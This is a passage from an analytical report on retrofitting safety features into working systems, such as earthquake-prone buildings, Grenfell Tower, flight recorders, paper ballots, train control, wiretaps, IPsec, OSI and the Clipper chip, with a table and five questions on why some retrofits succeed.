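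By 2025, councils had identified about 8,100 earthquake-prone buildings and taken about 1,500 off the list. *Focusing the earthquake-prone building system* (2025), from the Office of the Minister for Building and Construction, describes all 1,500 as strengthened or demolished. But the *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) from MBIE, the ministry in charge of building rules, explains that about 500 came off because new assessments found them strong enough. Owners had therefore strengthened or demolished only about 1,000, and MBIE thought these were mostly the easy ones.

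The remaining work would have been very expensive. MBIE put the total cost of the duty at NZ$10.9 billion, and some owners faced bills larger than the value of their buildings. Councils could go to court to have owners fined, or to get permission to do the work themselves and charge the owner. Wellington's council won such a case over two heritage buildings in 2021 but then decided that the work would cost too much. One was later demolished after a fire badly damaged it, and the other was still derelict in 2025.

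New Zealand's Parliament unanimously passed a reform on September 18, 2026, and most of it takes effect in July 2027, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand reforms earthquake-prone building rules* (2026). It removes about half of the listed buildings from the system, including all those in Auckland. It keeps tall, vulnerable concrete buildings and unreinforced brick and stone ones in the more dangerous zones. Under the minister's 2025 plan, about 1,200 owners would only have to secure façades and walls that could fall on a street or a neighbour, and about 220 would only have to fix the worst weaknesses of a concrete building. Another 840 buildings would stay on a public register, but their owners would not have to do anything. Only about 80 buildings would need a full retrofit.

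The case for the reform is that the old duty cost too much and was unlikely to be met. The New Zealand Government's *Govt delivers earthquake-prone building reforms* (2026) estimates that the reform will save NZ$8.2 billion and warns that unrealistic costs leave buildings derelict. Securing façades also addresses much of the danger for far less money, since falling masonry caused 70% of the Christchurch deaths, excluding those in the two concrete buildings. The economist Brian Easton, writing for interest.co.nz, had criticised the old duty because it cost about NZ$10 million per death avoided, far more than the country spends to save a life through health care or safer transport.

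The main argument against the reform is MBIE's own estimate that, if every owner complied with the rules, the risk to occupants and passers-by would be 30% higher under the new duty than under the old. The review's steering group warned that "low hazard" areas of New Zealand would count as medium or high in many other countries. Tenants of small brick buildings in country towns also lose the warning notice at the door. Olga Filippova, a property researcher who contributed to the review, told RNZ (2025) that the minister's message was more about saving money than lives, although she thought the changes brought the country closer to international practice.

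How much protection the new rules give up depends heavily on how many owners would have obeyed the old ones. MBIE's model estimates that full compliance would avoid NZ$181 billion of damage under the old rules and NZ$75 billion under the new ones. If the owners who complied had average buildings, 41% compliance with the old rules would have avoided as much damage as full compliance with the new ones. Wellington's council expected at least 63% of its buildings to be at risk of missing their 2025 and 2027 deadlines. That leaves at most 37% on track, which suggests that the old and new rules might have achieved similar results there. But some late owners would have finished eventually, and some owners will ignore the new rules too.

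The model is rough. It assumes that one earthquake strikes the whole country at once, and Beca's *Cost benefit analysis results for revised seismic risk mitigation approach* warns that the engineers who built the model did not have time to check all the data.

A cheaper duty that owners carry out is probably better than a strict one that councils can't enforce. The weaker change-of-use trigger is harder to defend. Someone who turns an old office block into flats is already paying for building work, and people will sleep there every night. The government replied that the stricter requirement discouraged redevelopment. That is true of some buildings, but the government could have exempted only those.

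### How a refurbishment made Grenfell Tower more dangerous

Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, opened in 1974 with one staircase. The design relied on concrete floors and walls to keep a fire inside the flat where it began. Firefighters would fight the fire there while everybody else stayed at home, so many people would rarely need the staircase at once.

A refurbishment that finished in 2016 wrapped the tower in insulation and aluminium panels to keep it warm and improve its appearance. The insulation could burn, and the panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. On June 14, 2017, a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen spread to the panels, climbed to the roof in about 20 minutes and entered flats on many floors. The advice to stay put stayed in force for nearly two hours after the first emergency call, and 72 people died.

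The original designers had separated the flats with concrete to contain fires. The concrete was still in place, but the new cladding let the fire travel round the outside. The staircase had been adequate only because fires stayed small, and nobody who chose the cladding had to show that they still would.

Renovation triggers did little to help. English rules generally allowed an owner to renovate an old building without bringing the rest of it up to modern standards, as long as the work did not make it less compliant. The refurbishment therefore did not have to include sprinklers or a second staircase. The rules did apply to the new cladding, and the public inquiry concluded that it broke them, but the people who inspected the work missed the violation.

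England's rules now require a second staircase in any new block of flats with a floor 18 metres or more above the ground if the developer applies for approval on or after September 30, 2026. The second staircase gives residents another way out if smoke or firefighters' hoses block the first. Projects that applied earlier can keep a single staircase if construction is sufficiently far along within 18 months, and existing towers are exempt.

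### The golden thread

The inquiry also found that the London Fire Brigade's basic information about Grenfell Tower was wrong or missing. The brigade had no floor plans when the fire began. This did less harm than it might have because most floors had the same layout, but floors in other buildings may vary more.

In 2018 Judith Hackitt, an engineer who reviewed the building rules for the government, proposed keeping a "golden thread" of information about a building from its design through the rest of its life. English law now requires it for blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Developers have to record what they build, and those responsible for occupied blocks have to keep a secure digital record of the structure, the fire protections and any changes. For existing blocks, the law makes an exception for information that owners can't reasonably obtain.

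That allowance is necessary because reconstructing the records is slow and often intrusive. The original builder may have closed decades ago, and surviving drawings may show what the architect intended rather than what workers installed. Surveyors have to remove panels to find out what is behind the cladding. In November 2024, more than seven years after the Grenfell fire, the National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, estimated that 9,000 to 12,000 buildings over 11 metres tall needed work on dangerous cladding. Up to 60% of them had not yet been identified.

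Even recent records can be unreliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (2024) found at least 56 buildings in the wrong category after asking the city which ones had been strengthened. The city's count of strengthened concrete buildings rose from 73 in January 2024 to 91 in April and 127 in mid-July, then fell to 101 in the final list that month. The city had all the permits, and most of the retrofits were less than ten years old, but it had joined its permit and address databases incorrectly. Some owners lost prospective tenants because the records wrongly listed their buildings as unsafe.

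When records are missing, an owner may also not know that a building lacks a protection. In 1968 a gas explosion brought down one corner of Ronan Point, a London tower made of prefabricated concrete panels, and the government told councils to strengthen similar buildings. Southwark council believed that four towers on its Ledbury estate had been strengthened. In 2017, after residents raised concerns about cracks, engineers found that the towers might never have been strengthened, and the council cut off the gas. Residents voted in 2021 to have all four demolished and replaced.

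## Flight recorders, train stops and wiretaps added to working systems

When engineers doubted the records of Southwark's towers, they could open up the buildings and look. But a conversation in a cockpit or a choice on a touchscreen leaves no trace unless a device records it at the time. Flight recorders are the best-known devices of this kind, and regulators made airlines fit them to aircraft already in service. Later retrofits gave trains a computer that can apply the brakes and telephone networks a way for the police to listen in.

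### Recorders on existing aircraft

An airliner carries two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores radio calls, the pilots' speech and background noise. Investigators can often use this audio to work out engine speed or when a warning sounded. Neither recorder affects how the aircraft flies, so engineers can add them without redesigning the systems that keep it in the air.

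*Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) recounts that US regulators ordered airlines to carry data recorders in the early 1940s and again in 1947, but withdrew both orders because no suitable device existed. A third order, in 1957, gave airlines until July 1958 to equip all their large aircraft that flew above 25,000 feet. The recorders scratched altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration onto metal foil that moved at six inches an hour. The last minute of a flight took up a tenth of an inch of foil, which investigators read through a microscope.

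The Federal Aviation Agency then required voice recorders in *Installation of Cockpit Voice Recorders in Large Airplanes* (1964). It had first proposed a deadline of July 1965 for jets and turboprops. One airline with 105 of these aircraft replied that it would have to take 31 out of service outside normal maintenance, and would lose about twice as much revenue as the recorders cost to install. The agency moved the deadline back a year so that airlines could do the work during scheduled maintenance. It also exempted small piston-engined airliners. This did little harm because those aircraft had few years of service left.

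A later exemption lasted much longer. In 1972 regulators required data recorders to store more measurements, but only on aircraft types certified after September 1969. New aircraft of older types were also exempt, so replacing old aircraft with them didn't end the exemption. An airline could buy a new Boeing 737, for example, with a recorder that met the 1957 rules.

The consequences of this became clear in the 1990s, when two 737s crashed at Colorado Springs and near Pittsburgh. Investigators suspected the rudder, but neither flight recorder had stored its position or how the pilots used the pedals. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, asked for an urgent retrofit of all 737s by the end of 1995. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, refused that deadline and in 1997 gave airlines until August 2001. Even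 then, the oldest airliners had to record only 18 to 22 measurements, compared with 88 for those built after August 2002. Newer aircraft already carry most of these measurements on digital data lines that a recorder can tap, but on an old aircraft each one may need a new sensor and wire.

Recorders also fail when they lose electrical power. The recorders on Swissair flight 111 stopped nearly six minutes before the plane hit the sea off Nova Scotia in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. Engineers have since developed a separate power supply that keeps a recorder running for ten minutes.

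### How a recorder erases its own evidence

A voice recorder runs in a loop. When its memory is full, it records over the oldest sound, and it continues until somebody cuts the power. An event therefore survives only if

time from the event to switching off ≤ length of the loop

The cockpit voice recorder's loop was originally 30 minutes long. The FAA's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008) lengthened it to two hours on many aircraft. Two hours is usually enough for a crash, because the crash stops the recorder, but it is often too short when a damaged aircraft lands safely and its systems stay on.

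On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the pilots returned safely. Under the airline's manual, pilots were supposed to pull the voice recorder's circuit breaker after an accident, but they didn't, and maintenance staff arrived too late to save the recording of the accident. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), the surviving audio began about 1 hour 20 minutes after the panel came off. The recorder kept only the last two hours of audio, so it must have run for about 3 hours 20 minutes after the panel came off. The data recorder still held about 68 hours of measurements, but they couldn't show why the captain and a flight attendant couldn't hear each other over the intercom.

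The investigation also lacked a paper record. Boeing workers had opened the panel in the factory so that others could repair rivets, and had closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody recorded the removal, although Boeing's rules required it and a record would have prompted an inspection. Investigators could establish from a photograph and marks on the metal that the bolts were missing, but not who had opened the panel, because nobody they interviewed admitted to knowing.

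The NTSB asked for 25-hour voice recorders in 2018, after an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a taxiway full of aircraft in San Francisco and its recorder overwrote the audio of the approach. By mid-2025 overwritten audio had hampered more than 20 further investigations. Europe has required 25 hours on large aircraft built since January 2021. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extends the requirement to new American aircraft but leaves out existing ones, partly because of the cost. The airline pays at most about $5,200 more for the longer recorder on a new aircraft, which needs a recorder anyway, but would have to buy a whole replacement for an existing one, at about $25,000. Buying replacements for the 23,273 existing aircraft the FAA counted would cost $582 million.

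L3Harris, which makes recorders and would profit from a retrofit, answered that the units are easy to swap. The FAA agreed for modern aircraft but expected more work on old ones. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft, which would cut the equipment cost to about $340 million. By then, Congress had already required the retrofit for airliners. FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* reminded operators in August 2026 that existing airliners must have 25-hour recorders by May 16, 2030, twelve years after the NTSB first asked for them on new aircraft. Smaller business aircraft can keep their two-hour recorders.

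Pilots' unions object that a 25-hour recording covers earlier flights that had nothing to do with the accident, and that employers or prosecutors might use it. The 1964 rule barred the FAA from using recordings to punish pilots, and that ban still applies. But the FAA concedes that it has no control over a recording once it returns the device to the airline. The unions have a good case for limiting how airlines use the recordings, but not for erasing evidence after two hours.

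### Votes that leave nothing to recount

A paperless voting machine never creates evidence, unlike a looping recorder, which creates it and later erases it. The voter touches a screen, and software writes the choice straight to memory. In November 2006 a Republican won a Florida seat in Congress by 369 votes. In Sarasota County, where his opponent was strong, about 18,000 ballots showed no choice in that race, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Those voters may have skipped the race or overlooked it on a confusing screen, or the machines may have lost their choices. Officials recounted the votes by querying the same machines again, which unsurprisingly changed nothing, as the American Statistical Association observed.

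GAO later ran three tests on the machines and found no fault. Election Updates, a blog on election research, quotes GAO's conclusion that the tests reduced the likelihood that the machines were to blame but could not give "absolute assurance". Investigators needed to know what 18,000 people had chosen months earlier, and the tests could not show that. Because the ballot is secret, officials couldn't trace a blank vote to a voter and ask what that person had intended. Florida moved most voters to paper ballots by 2008, too late to help recount the 2006 election.

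Rivest and Wack (2006), a cryptographer and a government computer scientist, proposed a standard that would have ruled out the Sarasota machines. They call a voting system software-independent if a fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome of an election. In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) suggests testing for this by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all of the system's software. If the adversary could steal an election with no risk of detection, the system is software-dependent.

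Rivest also distinguishes a strong form, in which officials can correct a wrong result without holding the election again. Hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner can meet it, since people can recount them by hand. Some cryptographic systems can too. Testing machines on election day doesn't meet even the basic standard, because malicious software might detect the test and behave properly until it ends.

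A small sample of paper ballots can be enough to check a result. Suppose a candidate wins by 2 percentage points in a race with 100,000 ballots. Each ballot that the software switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so it would have to switch at least 1,000 ballots, or 1%, to erase that lead. If officials compare 300 randomly chosen paper ballots with the electronic records, the chance that they find at least one switched ballot is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A closer race needs a larger sample. Under Rivest's definition, a system with paper ballots is software-independent even if officials never check them.

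Some counties kept their touchscreens and attached printers. Verified Voting, a group that campaigns for auditable elections, considers this weaker than a paper ballot. Voters see the printout through a plastic window and may not check it, so the machine could print the wrong name unnoticed. Replacing the machines works better but costs money. Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) reports that 96% of US ballots now have a paper trail that voters can check.

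Louisiana is the only state that doesn't use paper statewide, and a few mostly rural counties elsewhere can't afford to switch to paper (Votebeat, 2025). Two earlier attempts to replace Louisiana's machines failed, and some of the machines are about 35 years old (WBRZ, *Louisiana moves closer to choosing new voting machines*, 2026). The secretary of state estimates that a replacement that prints paper ballots will cost $100 million (Wollfarth, *New Louisiana voting machines will cost $100 million*, 2026).

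### Trains that brake by themselves

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and collided head-on with a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. The NTSB had been asking for automatic protection against such mistakes since a collision in Connecticut in 1969. A month after Chatsworth, Congress required this protection by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or the most poisonous chemicals.

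The system, called positive train control, needs to know where the train is and where it has to stop. A computer in the locomotive finds its position from satellite signals and the turning of the wheels, and compares it with a stored map of the track, its slopes and its speed limits. Radio messages report the state of signals and switches ahead and the location of any work crews. The crew or the railway's computers supply the train's length and weight. On level track, the distance the train needs to stop is roughly

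stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

where v is its speed, t is the time the brakes take to work along the whole train, and a is the rate at which they then slow it. Take a freight train at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) whose brakes need 10 seconds to take hold and then slow it by 0.2 metres per second every second. It travels 222 metres before the brakes work properly and 1,235 metres after that, for a total of nearly 1.5 km. At 40 km/h it needs only 420 metres. If the computer does this for every speed, it gets a braking curve, which gives the highest safe speed at each distance from a red signal.

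The computer recalculates the braking curve as the train moves and adds a safety margin. When the train gets close to the curve, an alarm warns the driver. If the driver doesn't slow down enough, the computer applies the brakes and the driver can't cancel them. If a signal's message doesn't arrive, the computer treats the signal as red. This fail-safe default can stop trains unnecessarily when the radio is faulty. The system can also brake too late if somebody enters the wrong train weight, and it doesn't detect a car stuck on a level crossing.

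The brakes needed little change. Since the 19th century, trains have used air pressure to hold the brakes off, so anything that lets the air out stops the train. Positive train control could let the air out by opening a valve. Most of the money went into the parts that signal the computer when to open it.

Railways had to survey their tracks, equip thousands of locomotives and put radios beside the line, using equipment from a few suppliers. The large freight railways had bought radio spectrum for the system, but commuter railways struggled to find any in crowded cities. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission halted work on thousands of antenna poles for about a year because the railways had not completed the reviews that protect historic and tribal sites.

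Compatibility between railways caused further delays. American locomotives often run on other companies' tracks, so a locomotive's computer has to be able to process messages from every railway it runs on. Amtrak had already installed a different system on its lines in the north-east, and some trains needed equipment for both. A railway that had finished its own work could still have to wait for the other companies that used its tracks, much as a network that signs its internet routes has to wait for other networks to check them.

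By late 2015 most railways were far behind. They warned that they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals on January 1 rather than break the law, and Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with up to two more years for those that had made enough progress. Congress couldn't have shut down the lines without stranding commuters and cutting off the chlorine that cities use to clean their water, whereas a browser maker can refuse a website because its users have other sites to visit.

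People died because train control was delayed. Eight died in Philadelphia in May 2015, when an Amtrak train took a 50 mph curve at 106 mph, and three died in Washington State in 2017, when another took a 30 mph curve at about 80. Working train control would have slowed both trains. The railways had it running on all 57,536 required miles, about two-fifths of the national network, in December 2020, five years after the original deadline.

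Industry estimates put the retrofit cost at about $15 billion, or $260,000 a mile. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration had calculated that the costs would be about 20 times the safety benefits. A collision that released chlorine in a city could have changed that calculation, but the money could probably have saved more lives elsewhere. The retrofit showed that a train stop can be added to a very large working system if someone will pay for the information it needs.

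### Wiretaps and the people who misuse them

In the old telephone network, police with a warrant could attach a device to a suspect's pair of wires. By the early 1990s, digital exchanges, call forwarding and mobile phones had made this much harder, because a call no longer had to pass through any one pair of wires. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which moved the tap into the network.

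The law requires telephone companies to be able to pick out one customer's calls when a court authorises it. The company's equipment has to deliver a copy of the conversation, along with details such as the numbers dialled, to a place the police choose. The company must do this without the customer noticing and without giving the police anybody else's calls. It doesn't have to decrypt calls if it doesn't hold the key.

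Congress set aside $500 million to adapt equipment that companies had installed by the start of 1995. The companies had to pay for changes to newer equipment themselves. If the government didn't pay to change an old exchange, the law let the company leave it as it was until replacing or substantially upgrading it. The FBI spent most of the money on software from the makers of exchanges, who could supply the same change to many companies at once. Regulators moved the main deadline from 1998 to 2000. They later extended the law to broadband and to internet calls that connect with the telephone network, and gave those services until May 2007 to comply.

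A telephone exchange that can secretly copy calls for the police can do the same for anyone who gains control of it. From about August 2004 to March 2005, unknown intruders used this capability in Vodafone's Greek mobile network to tap more than 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and several of his ministers.

Vodafone's exchanges came from Ericsson, and a software update in 2003 had installed functions for copying calls. Vodafone hadn't bought the accompanying program that staff would use to order wiretaps and keep a record of them. The intruders planted software that switched on the copying functions directly and sent each copy to one of 14 prepaid phones. Without the management program, Vodafone had no list of authorised wiretaps to compare with the ones running. The intruders' software also hid itself from the exchange's lists of running programs.

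In January 2005, an update to the intruders' software stopped some text messages from getting through. Ericsson investigated the failures and found the hidden code in March. Vodafone removed it before the police could trace the 14 phones. Much of the other evidence was also lost. The exchanges kept some logs for only five days because they were short of storage, a later upgrade wiped records of who had logged in, and staff had thrown away the visitors' book under a routine six-month rule.

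Hackers also targeted the American system. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into several large telephone companies and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed in November that the intruders had copied some information about court-ordered requests. A foreign government could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. The hackers also stole call records in bulk and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

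CALEA was only partly to blame. Salt Typhoon often got in through known router flaws that companies hadn't fixed, and telephone companies would hold call records even without a wiretap law. But the wiretap systems put the most sensitive requests in one place and connected it to networks that were already hard to defend. A cockpit recording is much less exposed, because someone usually has to remove the recorder from the aircraft to get it.

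The Greek exchanges received their copying functions in a routine update, while American companies had to add theirs to many exchanges already in use. Intruders targeted both, so when the functions were installed seems to have mattered less than who could reach them remotely and whether anyone kept a separate record of their use. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA also requires companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November, under new leadership, calling it unlawful and ineffective.

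In December 2024, while the hackers were still inside some networks, US officials advised people to use end-to-end encrypted messages and calls, which only the sender and the recipient can decrypt. Neither an intruder nor the police can read those messages through a telephone company's wiretap system.

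## Which features resist retrofitting, and when building in early fails

US law got wiretap functions into working telephone exchanges within about a decade. Source address filters are much simpler to install, yet many networks still lack them after 26 years. The amount of technical work therefore explains only part of why some retrofits succeed. Five questions account for much of the rest:

- Does the property need evidence that exists only if something records it at the time? Nobody could recount Sarasota's votes, because the machines kept no separate record of what voters chose.
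- Does it protect anyone before nearly everyone has it? A site that encrypts its pages protects its own visitors, while a network that filters its outgoing packets mostly protects strangers.
- Does it need information or structure that the design left out? C pointers carry no bounds, and most finished towers have no room for a second staircase.
- Is there a gatekeeper, or a boundary that everything has to cross, where someone can impose it?
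- How fast does the installed base turn over? Web certificates expire within months, but most buildings last for generations.

| Case | Evidence lost if not recorded | Helps early adopters | Needs something the design left out | Who can impose it | Turnover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing source filters | No | Hardly | No | Nobody | Not needed | 26% of tested networks still fail |
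| Route origin checks | No | Only where others check | Signed records | Large carriers, in part | Not needed | About 50% coverage |
| Web encryption | No | Yes | No | Browser makers | Fast | 95–99% of Chrome page loads |
| Certificate logs | Yes | Little | No | Browser makers | Fast | Major browsers require them |
| Caller ID signatures | No | Little | Switches that can carry them | Regulators, in part | Slow | Many calls arrive unsigned |
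| Memory safety | No | Yes | Bounds and lifetimes of data | Each program's owner | Slow for old code | Android's yearly flaws fell from 223 to under 50 |
| Weak ground storeys | No | Yes | Strength, within easy reach | City | About 1% a year | 76% finished |
| Brittle concrete | No | Yes | Strength, on many floors | City | About 1% a year | 6% finished |
| Flight recorders | Yes | Yes | Sensors, on old aircraft | Aviation regulators | Slow | On all airliners, with long exemptions |
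| Paper ballots | Yes | Yes | A record of each choice | States | Slow | 96% of US ballots have a paper trail |
| Train control | No | Partly | Positions, maps and signals | Congress | Slow | Complete, five years late |
| Telephone wiretaps | Yes | Yes | A place to copy calls | Regulators | Slow | Works, but intruders used it too |

The question about evidence sets a deadline. An airline can fit a better recorder to an old aircraft at any time and learn from later accidents, but no recorder can recover the rudder positions from a crash that has already happened. The other four answers determine whether a protection can spread and whether it can fit. As a rough rule, a late addition does well if

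(early adopters benefit *or* a gatekeeper can refuse those who lack it) *and* (existing units can take it *or* new units soon replace them)

Web encryption meets both conditions. Source filters would fit almost any network, but they fail the first condition because nothing pushes network operators to adopt them. Caller ID signatures also fail the first, because no phone company can realistically refuse every unsigned call. Strengthening brittle concrete buildings in Los Angeles fails the second. The city can order owners to do the work, but the old buildings are hard to retrofit and won't be replaced soon.

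Several cases fit the rule badly. Filters on *incoming* packets protect the network that installs them, yet most tested networks lack them, so a small benefit may not overcome neglect. Train control scored badly on nearly every question but still reached all the required track, because Congress made the railways pay for it. A bad score is therefore better read as a sign that a feature will be expensive to add than as proof that adding it is impossible. Old C code became safer without anyone replacing it, because people kept finding its bugs. The wiretap case shows that a feature can spread and then do harm. Grenfell Tower had protection from the start, but new cladding defeated it, a failure that none of the five questions would have revealed.

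### IPsec, a requirement without a way to share keys

The history of IPsec suggests that lateness is not the main problem, since even a protection specified in advance can fare poorly. IPsec encrypts and authenticates packets, so it can protect any application without changing it. The designers of IPv6 had a chance to correct the original internet's omissions, and their standards required every IPv6 device to support IPsec. In December 2011, *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Jankiewicz, 2011) reduced the requirement to a recommendation, on the grounds that other security tools suited some uses better and that small devices such as sensors might not have the capacity.

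Engineers disagreed about how much the requirement had achieved. In a mailing-list exchange that month, Fernando Gont called it mostly "words on paper", and a colleague who signed as merike (2011) agreed that many IPv6 devices had lacked IPsec for years. Beckman (2015) later wrote that the vast majority of devices had it. Both accounts could be true of their time, but a device can have IPsec without using it. test-ipv6.run's *How Does IPsec Work with IPv6?* notes that the requirement never meant devices would encrypt traffic automatically. CircleID's *Study Reports on Baseline of Global IPv6 Adoption* (2011) reported that file sharing made up more than 60% of IPv6 data at six large providers, and that most of the file-sharing programs made little effort to encrypt. The researchers could hardly have identified those programs if IPsec had been encrypting their packets.

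The main obstacle was probably setting up keys. Two computers can't use IPsec until they share keys and each has some reason to believe the other is genuine. The old rules required devices to accept keys entered by hand, but only recommended an automatic way to agree on them. Companies do use IpSec to link their offices, where manual entry works, but it is impractical between a reader and a million websites, where browsers rely on certificates.

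IPsec's designers had also tied the requirement to IPv6, which was slow to replace IPv4. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) reports that the share of users who could connect over IPv6 rose from under 1% in 2012 to nearly 50% by 2025, while IPv6 carried only about 8% of the traffic at a large Amsterdam exchange. Even if every IPv6 device had encrypted everything from the start, few people would have benefited in 2011. TLS, which was added late, worked over both IPv4 and IPv6 and protected far more people.

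### OSI, a complete design that arrived after its rival

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was a full set of network standards rather than a safety property, but its history tests the belief that careful specification beats patching a flawed system later. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces OSI to an international committee formed in 1977. OSI's architects divided communication into seven layers and planned to write standards for each. They soon had the support of IBM, the European Economic Community and governments on three continents. Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) adds that almost every government outside the United States actively opposed the internet's protocols, TCP/IP. Even the US government, which had paid for TCP/IP, told its agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers after August 1990.

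Russell blames OSI's failure largely on its open process. Anyone with an interest could take part, and IBM's delegates skilfully steered the discussion to suit IBM. When telephone engineers and computer scientists couldn't agree on how data should travel, the committee put both designs into the standard, which made it larger and harder to implement. Companies then had to buy the standards on paper, one copy at a time, whereas TCP/IP was free and already came with popular operating systems.

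Chiappa (2013) finds this account fairly accurate but thinks it dwells too much on committees. TCP/IP had a head start in users, and a network becomes more useful as more people join it. By the early 1990s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, many OSI committees were organising their own work by email over TCP/IP. The two explanations are compatible, since each year of negotiation gave TCP/IP another year to grow.

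Even so, OSI was not bound to fail at every point. Russell describes internet engineers in 1992 shouting down a proposal to adopt an OSI protocol as the successor to IPv4. Crocker (2013), who helped to lead their standards work, calls that account a gross mischaracterisation. He thought the protocol had a reasonable chance until a senior board chose it before the members had finished comparing the options. One part of OSI that survived is the format used for web certificates, whose extension field later held the receipts for certificate logs.

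### The Clipper chip, a hook that buyers could avoid

In April 1993 the White House proposed a chip that would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the government decrypt them. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, explain that the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies that would combine the halves when investigators had legal authority. The chip would also send each call's key with the call, in a form that could be unlocked only with the government's copy of the chip's key. The design built in this oversight feature before encrypted telephones were common.

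Only two of the 320 comments the government received on the Clipper chip were favourable, and in a 1994 poll 80% of Americans opposed it. That year the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and still keep the strong encryption. Kehl and colleagues call this the final blow. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because the store of keys would have attracted thieves and because software was making encryption almost free while Clipper needed special hardware. AT&T was the only company to sell a full product, at over $1,000 per unit. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the industry's warning that the wider policy would hold back American technology firms abroad decided that policy's fate.

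All these objections were stronger because buyers could choose something else. The government had no checkpoint where it could block ordinary encryption inside the United States. It could restrict exports, but it gave up most of that power in 1999. A telephone customer, by contrast, couldn't easily choose a network without wiretap functions.

Blaze also doubts that the police needed the chip. In 2010, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 reported wiretaps and still recovered the evidence in all six. That figure predates the spread of phones that encrypt their contents by default, so it is weak evidence about investigations today.

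The government had similar trouble with the Orange Book, a set of security criteria that turned the build-it-in doctrine into tests for commercial computers. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the government and vendors invested heavily in the scheme before both largely abandoned it. Lipner writes that vendors lost interest because evaluations were slow and expensive and rewarded features that customers did not value. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Stewart Baker, who publicly defended Clipper when he was the National Security Agency's chief lawyer, now describes sixty years of security standards and testing as "at best a partial success".

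### Extension fields that stopped working

Internet engineers often left room for protections they couldn't yet predict by reserving part of a message for future values and specifying how programs should handle values they don't recognise. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) collects cases in which these extension points failed because nobody had used them.

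TLS had a sound method for introducing new versions. The browser stated the newest version it supported, and the server answered with the newest one both supported. But new versions were rare, so programmers seldom learned that their servers, or devices along the route, failed when they received an unfamiliar version number. Announcing TLS 1.3 in the version field would have broken so many connections that engineers announced it in another part of the message instead.

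A bug in an unused feature causes no symptoms, so nobody reports it, and it spreads with each copy of the software. A few bad copies can be enough to block a change. TCP Fast Open, which was meant to start connections more quickly, failed on only a small share of routes, but Thomson and Pauly report that this prevented its deployment.

The remedy is to use the extension point before anyone needs it. With a technique called greasing, a browser adds a random, meaningless value to the options it offers. A correct server ignores the value, while a faulty one fails early, when its maker can still fix it easily. Greasing tests only whether programs tolerate unfamiliar values, and it can't test the old TLS version field. It also needs enough participants willing to accept some failures. Making everyday operation depend on the extension point works better. Email programs use named header fields even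 for basic delivery, so they regularly encounter unfamiliar fields and have to handle them.

Engineers can also make a neglected extension point usable again. For years, domain name lookup software switched off a set of extensions whenever a server mishandled them, so faulty servers stayed in use. In 2019 the makers of that software removed the workaround on an agreed date, and a small number of sites became unreachable to most users. IPv6's optional headers may have recovered too. APNIC's *IPv6 extension headers revisited* (2022) cites tests from 2016 in which between 11% and 45% of packets with such headers failed to arrive, depending on the header. A draft from the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, covers more than 23,000 networks and finds that packets with some of these headers now arrive about as reliably as ordinary traffic.

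Disuse does less damage to a feature when the correct response is very simple. The first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, required devices to discard any message with a different version number. They did, and later versions spread without much trouble. Most emergency controls have to do more than discard a message, so an operator who has never tested a stop button has little reason to trust it.

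These failures qualify the warning from Bommasani and colleagues that early design choices create lasting path dependencies. The choices that lasted were those people came to rely on. Writing a feature into a standard, or even building it into every device, did not make it last.

### How far twelve cases can carry the argument

Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, and the table has only 12 rows, too few to cover them. The questions also came from the cases they explain, so a good fit is unsurprising, and different questions might fit as well. The questions are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for calculating odds.

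The sample is also biased because the cases are famous. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* criticises inferring that AI is safe from a list of past technologies that all turned out to be safe. A list of notorious retrofit failures has the opposite bias, because people rarely write histories of additions that caused no trouble.

Intrusion detection is one such success. Bejtlich (2014), in *Strategy, Not Speed*, traces it to James Anderson, who wrote in 1972 that add-on security would not suffice. In 1980 Anderson proposed searching a computer's existing records for unusual behaviour. In 1985 Dorothy Denning and Peter Neumann argued for real-time monitoring because owners could neither fix all the flaws in their systems nor afford to replace the systems.

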